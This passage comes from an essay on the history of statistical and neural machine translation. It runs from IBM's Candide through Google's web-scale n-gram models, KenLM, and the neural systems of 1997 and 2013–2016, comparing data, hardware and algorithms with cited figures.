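| Legitimate translation, but with a different meaning from the official one | 18% |
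| Sensible English, but not a translation | 15% |
| Ungrammatical | 37% |

The group counted the first three rows as reasonable translations, 48% in all. One of its members then corrected the output using 776 keystrokes, compared with the 1,916 needed to type the official translations from scratch. The group estimated that this saved about 60% of the work, to the extent that keystrokes measure a translator's time. But keystrokes are a poor measure of that time. In ALPAC's trial, correcting machine output took as long as translating from scratch, because an editor has to read and think as well as type.

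The task was also very easy. Sharman (1990), in *An Introduction to Statistical Machine Translation*, adds that the test sentences had at most ten words, and the group itself called the 1,000-word task "very simple". The pilot is weaker evidence of translation quality than the daily output of SYSTRAN or METEO at the time. But the translation model used only about 1% of the available parallel text, and the method, unlike a rule-based program, offered an obvious way to use the rest.

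By 1993, the group had trained on 1,778,620 sentence pairs with vocabularies of 42,005 English and 58,016 French words. About 2.4 billion word pairings were possible, but only 25 million occurred together in any sentence pair, so the training program needed less than 100 megabytes of memory. After twelve training passes, 1.7 million pairings were left, about 39 French words for each English one.

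### Candide in the DARPA evaluations

The resulting system was called Candide. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes a version trained on 2.2 million sentence pairs. Training took 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen IBM workstations, or about ten days. By then the program also used some traditional linguistics. Before translating, it reduced inflected words to a common form, so it no longer had to learn separately that *parle* means "speaks" and *parlent* means "speak".

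DARPA's evaluators scored fluency and adequacy from 0 to 1. Between 1992 and 1993, Candide's fluency rose from 0.511 to 0.580 and its adequacy from 0.575 to 0.670. Over that period the group improved its models and retrained them on more text, including 100 million words of news, so the gain cannot be credited to either change alone.

Candide did not beat the leading rule-based system at first. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, reported that in unpublished DARPA tests it did significantly worse than SYSTRAN's French-to-English program, and that its quality varied much more from text to text. By January 1994 the picture had changed. White and colleagues published these scores for French-to-English systems:

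| Measure | Candide | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.781 | 0.851 (XLT) | 0.684 (SYSTRAN) |
| Fluency | 0.524 | 0.554 (XLT) | 0.339 (Winger) |
| Adequacy | 0.638 | 0.786 (XLT) | 0.548 (French Assistant) |

Readers now understood Candide's output better than SYSTRAN's, though not as well as that of XLT, another production system. Candide scored close to the top in fluency but well below it in adequacy, which fits its design. Fluency depends heavily on the language model, and English text was plentiful. Adequacy depends more on the translation model, which had learned mostly from parliamentary debates, whereas the test texts were newspaper articles, half of them about company finance. After about five years of work, the statistical program was competitive with commercial systems but not ahead of them.

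### Wilks's objections

Wilks thought that purely statistical translation had a natural ceiling. By his account, the IBM program stalled at about 40% acceptable sentences, and the group then raised that figure by adding dictionaries, word forms and other linguistic knowledge. He compared this to stone soup, the folk tale in which all the flavour comes from what people add to the pot. He suggested that the ceiling arose because languages are about half redundant, so statistics might get about half the sentences right. Gilbert King had used the same redundancy figure in 1956 as a reason for optimism.

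The redundancy argument was weak, since nothing links the share of words a reader can guess to the share of sentences a program can translate. Wilks also overstated how much of a retreat the linguistic additions were. Brown and colleagues had already announced in 1990 that they planned to add word forms and grammar, which they hoped to learn largely from data. Later developments also weakened his case. Statistical systems dominated the field until about 2015, most of them relied on IBM's alignment models, and the neural systems that replaced them used even less hand-written linguistics. But he was right about the 1990 design. Berger and colleagues attributed only 5% of Candide's errors to the search. In the other 95%, the model gave a good human translation a lower score than a bad one, so a faster search would have fixed very few errors.

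Wilks also considered even a four-word language model computationally prohibitive, but Google's web-scale models went past that limit within fifteen years. He noted that a ten-word sentence took an hour to translate, but correctly expected better hardware to reduce that time.

Wilks's example of a hard sentence was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". A translator into a language with grammatical gender has to know that "several" refers to the women, and Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting this right. He conceded that statistics could in principle cover any phenomenon given a large enough corpus, but thought the amount of text needed was impractical. General language models now handle such sentences routinely, after training on far more text than anyone had in mind in 1994.

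The objection that has held up best is that few language pairs had a parallel corpus like Hansard. Those that did were pairs SYSTRAN already translated fairly well, and creating such a corpus by hand for the others would have made the method far more expensive.

The IBM group was not especially confident either. At a 1992 conference, someone asked Robert Mercer, one of its leaders, how he would deal with the remaining errors. According to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), he replied, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

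### What was missing in 1950, 1965 and 1980

Brown and colleagues' claim about hardware can be checked with a rough calculation. The first pilot used 40,000 sentence pairs with about 20 words on each side, which makes 40,000 × 20 × 20 = 16 million word pairings per pass. At ten operations per pairing and ten passes, Model 1 needs about 1.6 × 10⁹ operations. The same calculation for the 1993 corpus, with about 16 words per side, gives 5 × 10¹⁰. The estimates for the other two tasks assume that an early-1990s workstation did ten million useful operations a second. At that rate, an hour for a ten-word sentence is 3.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, and Candide's full training is 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about 300 times what the trend of Sevilla and colleagues implies for a notable project of 1994.

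The speed of earlier machines can be estimated from the IBM 701, which did 2,000 multiplications a second in 1954. A gain of five orders of magnitude in forty years is a tenfold gain every eight years. At that rate, machines would have done about 600 operations a second in 1950, 50,000 in 1965 and 4 million in 1980.

| Task | 1950 | 1965 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on the pilot corpus | 1 month | 9 hours | 7 minutes |
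| Model 1 on the 1993 corpus | 2.6 years | 12 days | 3.5 hours |
| Translating one ten-word sentence | 1.9 years | 8 days | 2.5 hours |
| Training Candide | 7,000 years | 80 years | 1 year |

All of these figures could be off by a factor of ten or more. The fastest supercomputers of 1965 and 1980 were perhaps twenty times faster than the table assumes, but few researchers could have had one to themselves for weeks.

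The claim holds for 1950. Brown and colleagues wrote in 1993 that any statistical approach was then doomed to "computational starvation", and even the smallest experiment would have occupied a leading computer for a month. Memory was a worse problem. The IBM 701's drums held less than 40 kilobytes, about 1/2,500 of what the 1993 training program needed. Memory was still short in 1965. The World's Fair machine's disc held about 8 megabytes, and a program could not have updated its counts there because the disc was photographic.

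The shortage of text is a less convincing obstacle. By ALPAC's figures, preparing a text for the Air Force's computer cost about $4 per 1,000 words. At that price, typing in the pilot's 1.6 million words would have cost about $6,400, and all 200 million words of IBM's Hansard text about $800,000. The US government could have paid for a large parallel corpus out of the roughly $20 million it spent before ALPAC, but nobody had a method that would have justified the expense.

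Expectation-maximisation was also missing in 1965, though a cruder procedure would have partly worked. The IBM group's first attempt, in 1988, was roughly one pass of the algorithm, though the group did not know this at the time. Pairs such as *eau* and "water" are so strongly correlated that almost any counting method finds them. Fertility, distortion and the rarer words were much harder.

By 1980, most of the obstacles were gone. A leading computer could have run the pilot training in minutes, the algorithm had been published, and so had the Canadian debates of 1974–78 that Sharman cites. Researchers still had to apply the methods of speech recognition to translation, including a reliable way to estimate the probabilities of rare word sequences, which was published only in 1980. Sharman notes that most linguists had also turned away from statistics under the influence of Noam Chomsky. The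 last eight or ten years of delay were therefore due mainly to a lack of ideas and of people willing to try them. Hardware also contributed to this delay, because speech researchers developed their methods by running them on computers.

Suppose somebody in 1965 had known everything the IBM group knew in 1993. With the computers of the day, they could have built a program with a vocabulary of perhaps 1,000 words that took a week to translate a short sentence. The Air Force's rule-based machine had 170,000 entries, and a related machine at the World's Fair translated about 20 words a second. The statistical method would have performed far worse, and a sensible funder would have stopped paying for it.

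## Google's web-scale language models, 2005–2013: more data and machines with a simpler algorithm

By 2005, the text and computing power that statistical translation had lacked in 1965 were plentiful. The text behind IBM's Candide included 100 million words of English news. Google trained its translation system's language model on up to 2 trillion words, about 20,000 times as many, and translations improved even though Google estimated the probabilities with a cruder method than researchers normally used. This is the clearest case in the statistical period of scale making up for a simpler algorithm, but text and computing power grew together, so their contributions are hard to separate.

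### From words to phrases

In IBM's models, each French word came from a single English word. That works badly for expressions such as *pomme de terre*, whose three words together mean "potato". Phrase-based translation, which researchers developed around 2000, cuts a sentence into short runs of words, translates each run as a unit and can then reorder the results. The runs don't have to be grammatical phrases, so the method can use "of the" as well as "the potato".

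To build its table of phrases, the system first links the individual words of each sentence pair with IBM's alignment models. It then stores every run of words whose links all lead to one run in the other language. Word order and agreement within a stored phrase are usually right, because a human translator wrote it. This phrase-based approach was the best-performing statistical method of the time, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2005 workshop on parallel texts.

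Franz Och, one of its inventors, also changed how such systems combine their parts. IBM had multiplied the language model's probability by the translation model's. Och's procedure gives each part an adjustable weight and searches for the weights that produce the highest BLEU score on a sample of translated sentences. It could therefore give more weight to a very good language model.

### Och's 2005 keynote

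Och joined Google in 2004 and gave an invited talk at the workshop in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes his results slide as a bar chart of translation quality against the number of training words. Quality rose with every increase in text. The last bar showed a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. That system beat the previous best by a margin that people in the room had thought impossible.

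According to Saphra and colleagues, established academics expected reviewers to reject their pending grant applications. Doctoral students wondered whether their unfinished dissertations still mattered, and many researchers considered moving to industry or another field. This account relies on the memory of one co-author who was present, and the paper presents it as a parallel to the mood after ChatGPT, so it may be somewhat dramatized. But the researchers had good reason to worry, because Google had raised the score simply by giving the language model more text, which no university could afford to do.

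### Counting words with Stupid Backoff

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes the method behind the slide. The model consists of counts of n-grams, which are n consecutive words or punctuation marks. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides (2013), "please close the" occurs 13,951 times in a very large collection of English, and "door" follows it 3,380 times. The estimated probability that "door" comes next is therefore 3,380 / 13,951 = 0.24.

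The trouble starts with runs that never occurred. "Please close the first" has a count of zero in the same collection, yet "Please close the first window" is a perfectly good sentence. A probability of zero would rule out every translation that contained it. Google's method, which Brants and colleagues named Stupid Backoff, drops the earliest word of the context, tries again and applies a fixed penalty:

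S(word after context) = count(context and word) / count(context), if that run occurs in the text;

S(word after context) = 0.4 × S(word after the shortened context), if it does not.

Once no context is left, the score is the word's share of the whole text. If "close the first" is missing too, the program backs off twice, to "the first", which accounts for 198 million of the 23.1 billion occurrences of "the". The score for "first" is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.0086 = 0.0014, which is above zero but about 180 times lower than the score for "door".

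These scores are not true probabilities, because the scores of the words that occurred after "please close the" already add up to 1, and every other word in the vocabulary adds a little more. The standard method, Kneser–Ney smoothing, avoids this by subtracting a small amount from each count and sharing the total among the unseen runs. When it falls back on shorter runs, it also considers how many different words each word follows. "Angeles" is common but nearly always follows "Los", so Kneser–Ney gives it a low probability after an unfamiliar context, whereas Stupid Backoff would use its raw frequency.

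The crude method is much easier to spread over many computers. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) describe how each machine counts the n-grams in its own portion of the text, and other machines then add up the counts for each n-gram. N-grams whose counts the program must divide by one another go to the same machine, so a score needs only a division and sometimes a penalty. Kneser–Ney requires further passes over all the data to calculate the discounts and make the probabilities add up to 1.

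With Stupid Backoff, Google could use the full 2 trillion words, which produced a model of 300 billion n-grams. Kneser–Ney gave better translations on small collections of text, but the gap narrowed as the text grew. This makes sense because a program with more text finds the full run of words more often and backs off less, so the way it backs off matters less. Chen and Goodman (1999) had already found that the amount of training data affected the ranking of smoothing methods more than any other factor they tested. Stupid Backoff is therefore an extreme case of an improvement that depends on scale, since it helped only a team with a thousand processors and was worse than Kneser–Ney for a team with one computer and a small corpus.

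### What a doubling of text was worth

Brants and colleagues found that each doubling of the language model's training text added about 0.5 BLEU for news text but only about 0.15 for general web text. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would add about 5 points with news text and 1.5 with web text.

| Increase in text | Gain from news text (BLEU) | Gain from general web text (BLEU) |
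|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Steady gains on Och's slide thus required exponential growth in text. To gain 5 points from general web text alone, Google would have needed to double the amount about 33 times, to roughly ten billion times as much.

At these rates, language-model text also cannot explain all the progress of the period. On the hidden Chinese-to-English test that NIST reused, the system from Canada's National Research Council gained 8.9 BLEU between 2008 and 2012. At 0.5 BLEU per doubling of news text, that gain would have required about 200,000 times as much text, which did not exist. The calculation is rough because a BLEU point is not the same size on every test, but most of the gain probably came from better methods and more parallel text.

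### How universities caught up

For several years, large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English. According to Saphra and colleagues, open-source tools and collaborations between small laboratories narrowed that lead but eliminated it only in 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware clearly won translation into English at WMT. They give credit most of all to KenLM, Kenneth Heafield's free program for building and searching language models.

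*Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, 2013) compared the computing resources its method needed with those Google's needed. Both models below use Kneser–Ney smoothing.

| | Google, 2007 | KenLM, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 31 billion words | 126 billion tokens |
| Machines | 400 | 1 |
| Time | 2 days | 2.8 days |
| Text processed per machine per day | 39 million words | 45 billion tokens |

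The last row, which is derived from the others, differs by a factor of about 1,160. If machines doubled in power every two years, hardware progress explains a factor of 8. The remaining factor of about 145 came from better software and from the size of the 2013 machine, which had 140 gigabytes of memory and was probably equivalent to several of Google's machines. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

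A smaller test isolates the effect of the software. Heafield and colleagues ran KenLM and SRILM, an older program many researchers used, on the same computer and the same 302 million tokens. KenLM needed 25% of SRILM's processor time and 8% of its memory. The time saving is a compute-equivalent gain of about 4, but the 13-fold memory saving was more important because SRILM had to keep all its n-grams in memory and stopped working when memory ran out.

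KenLM keeps most of the data on disk. It counts n-grams until its memory is full, sorts them, writes them out as a block and later merges the blocks. Sorting puts n-grams with the same context next to each other, so the program can add up the totals for "please close the" in one pass through the file, without searching. Google's version copied the data between machines three times in each step when once would have been enough. These differences did not change the mathematics of the model, and the sorting techniques were old.

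The larger model improved the University of Edinburgh's system by 0.8 BLEU in each of three languages. Its score for translation from Czech, for example, rose from 27.4 to 28.2. The gain is small but meaningful, because the same system ran with and without the extra model and improved equally in all three languages.

Better software replaced much of the spending, but not all of it. The finished model took up 643 gigabytes even after compression, and the researchers had to move it to a computer with a terabyte of memory before they could translate with it. They also needed text, which they took from ClueWeb09, a public collection of web pages. They caught up with what Google had done six years earlier, at a point where each further doubling brought Google little improvement. Better software made a known result much less expensive but did less to improve the best result available.

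### Data or machines

Extra computing power alone would have done almost nothing for Google, because counting the same text again produces the same counts. At most, a faster machine would have made Kneser–Ney smoothing practical, when its advantage was already shrinking. Extra text alone would have been useless, because a translation program looks up huge numbers of n-grams for each sentence in an unpredictable order, and hard disks are too slow for that. The model has to fit in memory, on one machine or across many.

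Still, the text deserves more credit than the computation. Counting a word of news takes the same effort as counting a word of general web text, but doubling the news text raised BLEU more than three times as much as doubling the web text. The Edinburgh result suggests that this difference wasn't due to diminishing returns, even though Google's web models were larger than its news models. Heafield and colleagues added 126 billion tokens of general web text to a system that already had 7 billion, a little over four doublings, and gained 0.8 BLEU. That is 0.19 BLEU per doubling, close to Google's rate for web text, at sizes where Google had still been gaining far more from news. The tests and languages differed, but the kind of text seems to have mattered more than the amount.

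Calculation was not especially scarce either. Candide's training had taken 150 processor-days in the early 1990s. The 126-billion-token model used over a thousand times as much text but took only 5.4 processor-days, partly because the processors were much faster and partly because counting takes little computation. Memory was the hardware that made the difference, as Gilbert King had expected in the 1950s. A phrase table is much like the store of word pairs and triplets that King planned, except that a program compiles the entries.

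The size of the jump in 2005 was also partly due to timing. Saphra and colleagues believe that researchers had ignored the growth in computing power for too long, and that Google's engineers were the first to take advantage of it. Once they had caught up with the available hardware, each further doubling of text required twice as much hardware, or a wait until hardware was twice as good. Companies with money to spend then looked for quicker gains elsewhere.

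### Close to a plateau

Google was also running out of translated text. The blog post *The End of the Road for "The More Data The Better" Assumption?* (2011) quotes a press article in which Google said that each doubling of translated data brought a gain of about 0.5% and admitted that "there isn't that much more data in the world". The quotation is second-hand and it is unclear what the percentage measures, but a later experiment supports the general point. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) shows the BLEU scores of English-to-Spanish systems as the parallel corpus doubled ten times.

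| Parallel text (millions of English words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 24 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 386 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

With the large language model, the system needed only 24 million words of parallel text to match the plain system's score with 386 million. Text in one language, which is much cheaper than translations, had replaced fifteen-sixteenths of the parallel text. But the better system was also closer to its limit. Its first three doublings of parallel text added 4.4 BLEU, and its last three added only 1.2. A neural system trained on the whole corpus scored higher, at 31.1, so better translation was still possible with the same data.

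One reason for the plateau is that an n-gram model uses only the last few words to predict the next one. In "The reports that the committee had asked for last year were late", a five-gram model chooses between "was" and "were" based only on "asked for last year". More training text would not help, because the subject, "reports", falls outside those four words. Longer runs of words would not have solved the problem either. The model of Heafield and colleagues had 14 different three-word runs for every 100 tokens of text, but 47 different five-word runs. Almost all still longer runs would be new, so the program would have nothing to count.

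A parser can connect "reports" with "were" across any distance, so researchers built many systems that used syntax, and some that used representations of meaning. These often did better than plain phrase-based systems when training text was scarce. Google tested such ideas at full scale whenever they showed promise, according to Saphra and colleagues, but its statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when neural translation replaced it in 2016. They argue that this happened because a larger corpus already supplies most of what linguistic knowledge would add. For example, splitting Arabic words into stems and affixes helps when a given form is rare in the training text, but helps much less when nearly all the forms appear many times.

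The evaluation metric may also have contributed. Phrase-based systems are good at producing the short matching word sequences that raise BLEU scores, and critics warned as early as 2005 that the metric might favour these systems. Correcting one distant verb changes a single word, so it barely raises the score even if it makes the sentence understandable. Syntax may therefore have helped readers more than the published results suggest, but a company that tuned its system on BLEU had little reason to accept slower software for a gain it could barely measure.

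## Neural translation in 1997 and in 2013–2016: one idea on two generations of hardware

Phrase-based systems could not connect words that were far apart, even when trained on more text. A neural network can carry information across a whole sentence. Researchers built small neural translators in 1997, mostly dropped the idea, and returned to it around 2013 with graphics processors (GPUs). By 2016 neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones. Of all the episodes in the record, this one comes closest to the same idea being tried twice on different hardware, although the amount of text, the training methods and parts of the design had also changed.

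### The networks of 1997

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and usually squeezes the total into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer, and an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. A recurrent network also feeds its previous state back in, so it can process a sentence one word at a time.

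*Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) described a network that turned the source sentence into a list of numbers and then produced the translation from that list. Forcada and Ñeco adapted it from a 1990 network by Jordan Pollack that compressed a sequence and then reconstructed it. Others had already joined two of Pollack's networks, one per language, but Forcada and Ñeco's version was easier to train. They showed that it could learn "simple translation tasks".

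In *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal (1997) worked with computer-generated sentences about shapes, such as "the large circle which is above the medium dark square", with a vocabulary of about 30 words. They used a single recurrent network, without a separate encoder and decoder. For the harder of two tasks, it had 140 hidden units and 80,360 connections, took a window of 14 Spanish words as input, and produced English one word at a time. They compared it with finite-state transducers, which move from state to state as they read and output words along the way. Both learned from the same sentence pairs, and the table shows the share of 6,000 new sentences that each translated exactly.

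| Spanish-to-English task | Training pairs | Neural network | Best transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 500 | 86.7% | 18.9% |
| Simple | 1,500 | 97.9% | 58.7% |
| Harder | 500 | 53.1% | 1.1% |
| Harder | 3,000 | 98.4% | 48.7% |

The transducers needed about 5,000 sentence pairs to match a network trained on 500. But they took minutes to train, while the networks took "days and even weeks". Because of the computing time, the group tested fewer training set sizes in the simple Spanish-to-English task. To shorten training, they suggested pruning the networks and encoding words more compactly than with one unit per word.

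In *Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn (2017) called the 1997 models strikingly similar to the neural systems of twenty years later. He thought the 1997 models had too little data for anything but toy examples, and that realistic training would have needed far more computation than anyone had.

### Translating three words

The revival of 2013–2016 used the same basic encoder-decoder plan as Forcada and Ñeco's 1997 work. Forcada described the resemblance as a coincidence in *Making sense of neural machine translation* (2017).

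1. The encoder looks up a list of numbers for "the" and combines it with an initial state to give a new state, h₁.
2. It combines h₁ with the numbers for "white" to give h₂, and h₂ with those for "house" to give h₃. This last state has to represent the whole sentence.
3. The decoder starts from h₃ and calculates a probability for every word in its French vocabulary. If training has gone well, *la* has the highest.
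4. The decoder takes in *la* along with its own state and calculates the probabilities again, which gives *maison*. The next round gives *blanche*, and the one after that a marker that ends the sentence.

The system usually keeps several partial translations at each step and discards the less probable ones. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the correct French words more probable. The system has no phrase table, separate language model or list of word alignments.

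Kalchbrenner and Blunsom revived this plan at Oxford in 2013. According to Koehn, the early systems translated short sentences reasonably well but did much worse as sentences grew longer. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found the same, and also that unknown words made translations much worse. Length causes trouble because h₃ has the same number of values whether the sentence has three words or sixty.

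Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, got around much of this by using a large network and simply reversing the order of the English words. Their four-layer encoder and decoder represented a sentence with 8,000 numbers. The reversal put the first English words next to the first French ones, which made training easier. This alone raised the BLEU score from 26.2 to 30.6, though they said they did not fully understand why it worked so well.

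Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead removed the need to fit the sentence into one fixed-length list. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a state for every word. Before the decoder produces a French word, a small extra network gives each English state hⱼ a score eⱼ for its relevance to the next word. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the states:

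αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ), and c = Σ αⱼhⱼ.

This mechanism is called attention. If the scores before *maison* are 0 for "the", 1 for "white" and 2 for "house", their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which total 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights in the second row below. The other two rows use the same scores in a different order.

| French word | Weight on "the" | Weight on "white" | Weight on "house" |
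|---|---|---|---|
| *la* | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| *maison* | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| *blanche* | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The weights serve the same purpose as IBM's word alignments, but they can be partial. The choice of *la* over *le* depends on the noun being feminine, so it helps to give some weight to "house" as well as "the". Back-propagation trains the scoring network along with the rest of the system, without labels showing which words correspond.

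In one long test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain encoder-decoder translated the quoted phrase into the French for "based on his state of health". The version with attention translated it correctly.

### Which changes were necessary

| | Castaño and colleagues, 1997 | Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
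| Training time | Days to weeks | About 10 days on 8 GPUs | 10.5 days on 1 GPU |
| Training text | Up to 3,000 sentence pairs | 12 million sentence pairs | 348 million words |
| Vocabulary | About 30 words | 160,000 English, 80,000 French | 30,000 in each language |
| Recurrent units | Simple | Long short-term memory | Gated units, a similar design |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | Gradient descent without momentum | Adadelta, from 2012 |
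| Attention | No | No | Yes |

Sutskever and colleagues' system comes closest to testing the old design on new machines, because most of its components existed in 1997. It used long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published that year. It had no attention, and its optimiser was simpler than the one Castaño and colleagues had used. It scored 34.8 BLEU on English-to-French news, against 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline, so matching phrase-based translation required neither attention nor a new optimiser.

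LSTM, or something like it, was probably needed for longer sentences. Back-propagation sends the error signal back through the sentence one word at a time and multiplies it by a factor at each step. If the factor is 0.8, only about a thousandth of the signal remains after 30 words, so the network can hardly learn that the first word affected the last. LSTM units keep the factor close to 1, and at 0.99 about three-quarters of the signal survives over the same distance. Simple units were good enough for short sentences about squares and circles, but nobody in 1997 had the computing power to find out how badly they did on longer ones.

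A shortage of text was not the main obstacle. By 1994, IBM's Candide had 2.2 million sentence pairs, more than 700 times as many as Castaño and colleagues used. At about 16 words a sentence, that is 35 million words, more than neural systems later needed to outperform plain phrase-based ones.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each word, two to use the weight and four to work out how to adjust it. For the largest 1997 network, 2,000 passes through 3,000 sentence pairs, at 15 words a sentence, would have taken about 4 × 10¹³ operations. (The number of passes is a guess, based on the 1,000 to 3,000 that a smaller network in the same study needed.) A workstation doing 30 million useful operations a second would have needed 17 days, which fits the "weeks" the group reported.

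One of the 2014 networks used 32 million weights for each English word and 112 million for each French one. Training it for 7.5 passes through the corpus took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 50,000 times as many. The same workstation would have needed more than 2,000 years, and over 200 years even on Candide's smaller corpus. ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, did about a trillion operations a second. At full speed it could have trained the network in under a month, but the US government reserved it for simulating nuclear weapons.

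By 2014, one GPU could process about 1,700 words a second in training, roughly 25,000 times the speed assumed for the 1997 workstation. A doubling every two years would have given only a factor of about 360. The rest came mainly from the GPU's design, which lets it do the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. That suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but does little for a phrase-based system, which looks up entries scattered across memory.

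In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Saphra and colleagues apply this to translation. Chipmakers had turned to parallel designs because shrinking transistors no longer kept power consumption under control. GPUs, built for graphics, then happened to suit neural networks.

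The hardware argument explains the timing well, but it explains less well why neural translation won by so much once the hardware was available, or why the first attempts on GPUs still lost. A single LSTM network that read the English in the normal order scored 7 points below the phrase-based baseline. To beat the baseline, Sutskever and colleagues had to reverse the word order and combine the predictions of five networks. GPUs also weren't good at every part of the task. When Google timed its 2016 system on about 6,000 sentences, translation took 1,322 seconds on a machine's ordinary processors, 3,028 with a GPU and 384 with the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google had designed for neural networks.

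Attention also saved a lot of computation. Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without it for almost the same time, 111 and 108 hours, on the same model of GPU and the same text. Attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, even though the network that used it was slower and completed only half as many training updates. Because the hardware and data were the same, this is unusually clear evidence that the improvement came from the idea.

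The revival was also less sudden than a gap from 1997 to 2013 suggests. Holger Schwenk had added neural language models to statistical systems by 2007, and other researchers were slow to follow mainly because the models needed so much computation. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, calls the whole development "a gradual evolution" and notes that such models had appeared in the WMT competitions since 2011. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues used an encoder-decoder only to score the phrase pairs of an ordinary phrase-based system. The 2014 work therefore combined the 1997 idea with several years of experience in training large networks.

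### From one entry to nearly all of them

At WMT in 2015, only one team entered a purely neural system, and the best statistical systems beat it. In 2016 a neural system won in almost every language pair, and in 2017 almost all the entries were neural. Neural systems' scores on the 2014 English-to-French news test also rose quickly.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Attention network, 2014 | 28.5 |
| Single LSTM network, reversed input, 2014 | 30.6 |
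| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM networks combined, 2014 | 34.8 |
| Best phrase-based system of WMT 2014 | 37.0 |
| Google, single network, 2016 | 39.0 |
| Google, eight networks combined, 2016 | 41.2 |

The attention network's low score is mostly due to its small vocabulary. The network used 30,000 words in each language and replaced all others with an "unknown" marker. On sentences with no unknown words it scored 36.2, slightly above the phrase-based system's 35.6. A larger vocabulary would have helped, but the decoder calculates a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step, so adding words slows it down.

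Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, solved this by splitting rare words into pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud". A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces could then produce almost any word. It scored about 1 BLEU point higher than a whole-word model when translating into French, and 1.5 points higher when translating into German.

They also used eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Ordinary stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Adding each layer's input to its output fixed this, because the error signal could then pass through the stack more easily. This technique is of little use to someone whose hardware can only handle two layers.

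Training one English-to-French network took six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. If each GPU sustained 2.8 trillion operations a second, the rate Google researchers assumed for this chip a year later, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training eight networks to combine takes eight times as much. Wu and colleagues give no total for the networks behind Google Translate, but they trained those networks for more steps, on 100 to 1,000 times as much text.

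BLEU is unreliable for comparing systems as different as these, so Google's human ratings matter more. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
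| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google summed this up as about 60% fewer translation errors, but the raters did not count errors. The percentage is the share of the ratings gap between phrase-based and human translation that the neural system closed. For French to English that gap was only 0.36 points, so a small change in the ratings would change the percentage a lot. The sentences were also fairly simple and came without context. Still, the neural system closed more than half of the gap in all six directions.

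The same study gives another reason to be careful with BLEU. Google tuned some of its networks directly on a score much like BLEU. This raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Better only with enough text

All these comparisons used millions of sentence pairs. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of less data. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on a parallel corpus of 386 million words, then on half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1,024. The phrase-based columns below are already familiar because Khayrallah and Koehn later reprinted the scores.

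| Parallel text (millions of English words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 24 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 386 | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

At a score of 1.6, the output was useless. With the smallest corpus, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". It had learned to write text that resembled bureaucratic Spanish, but not to translate. The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words, but needed more than 100 million to overtake the phrase-based system with a large language model.

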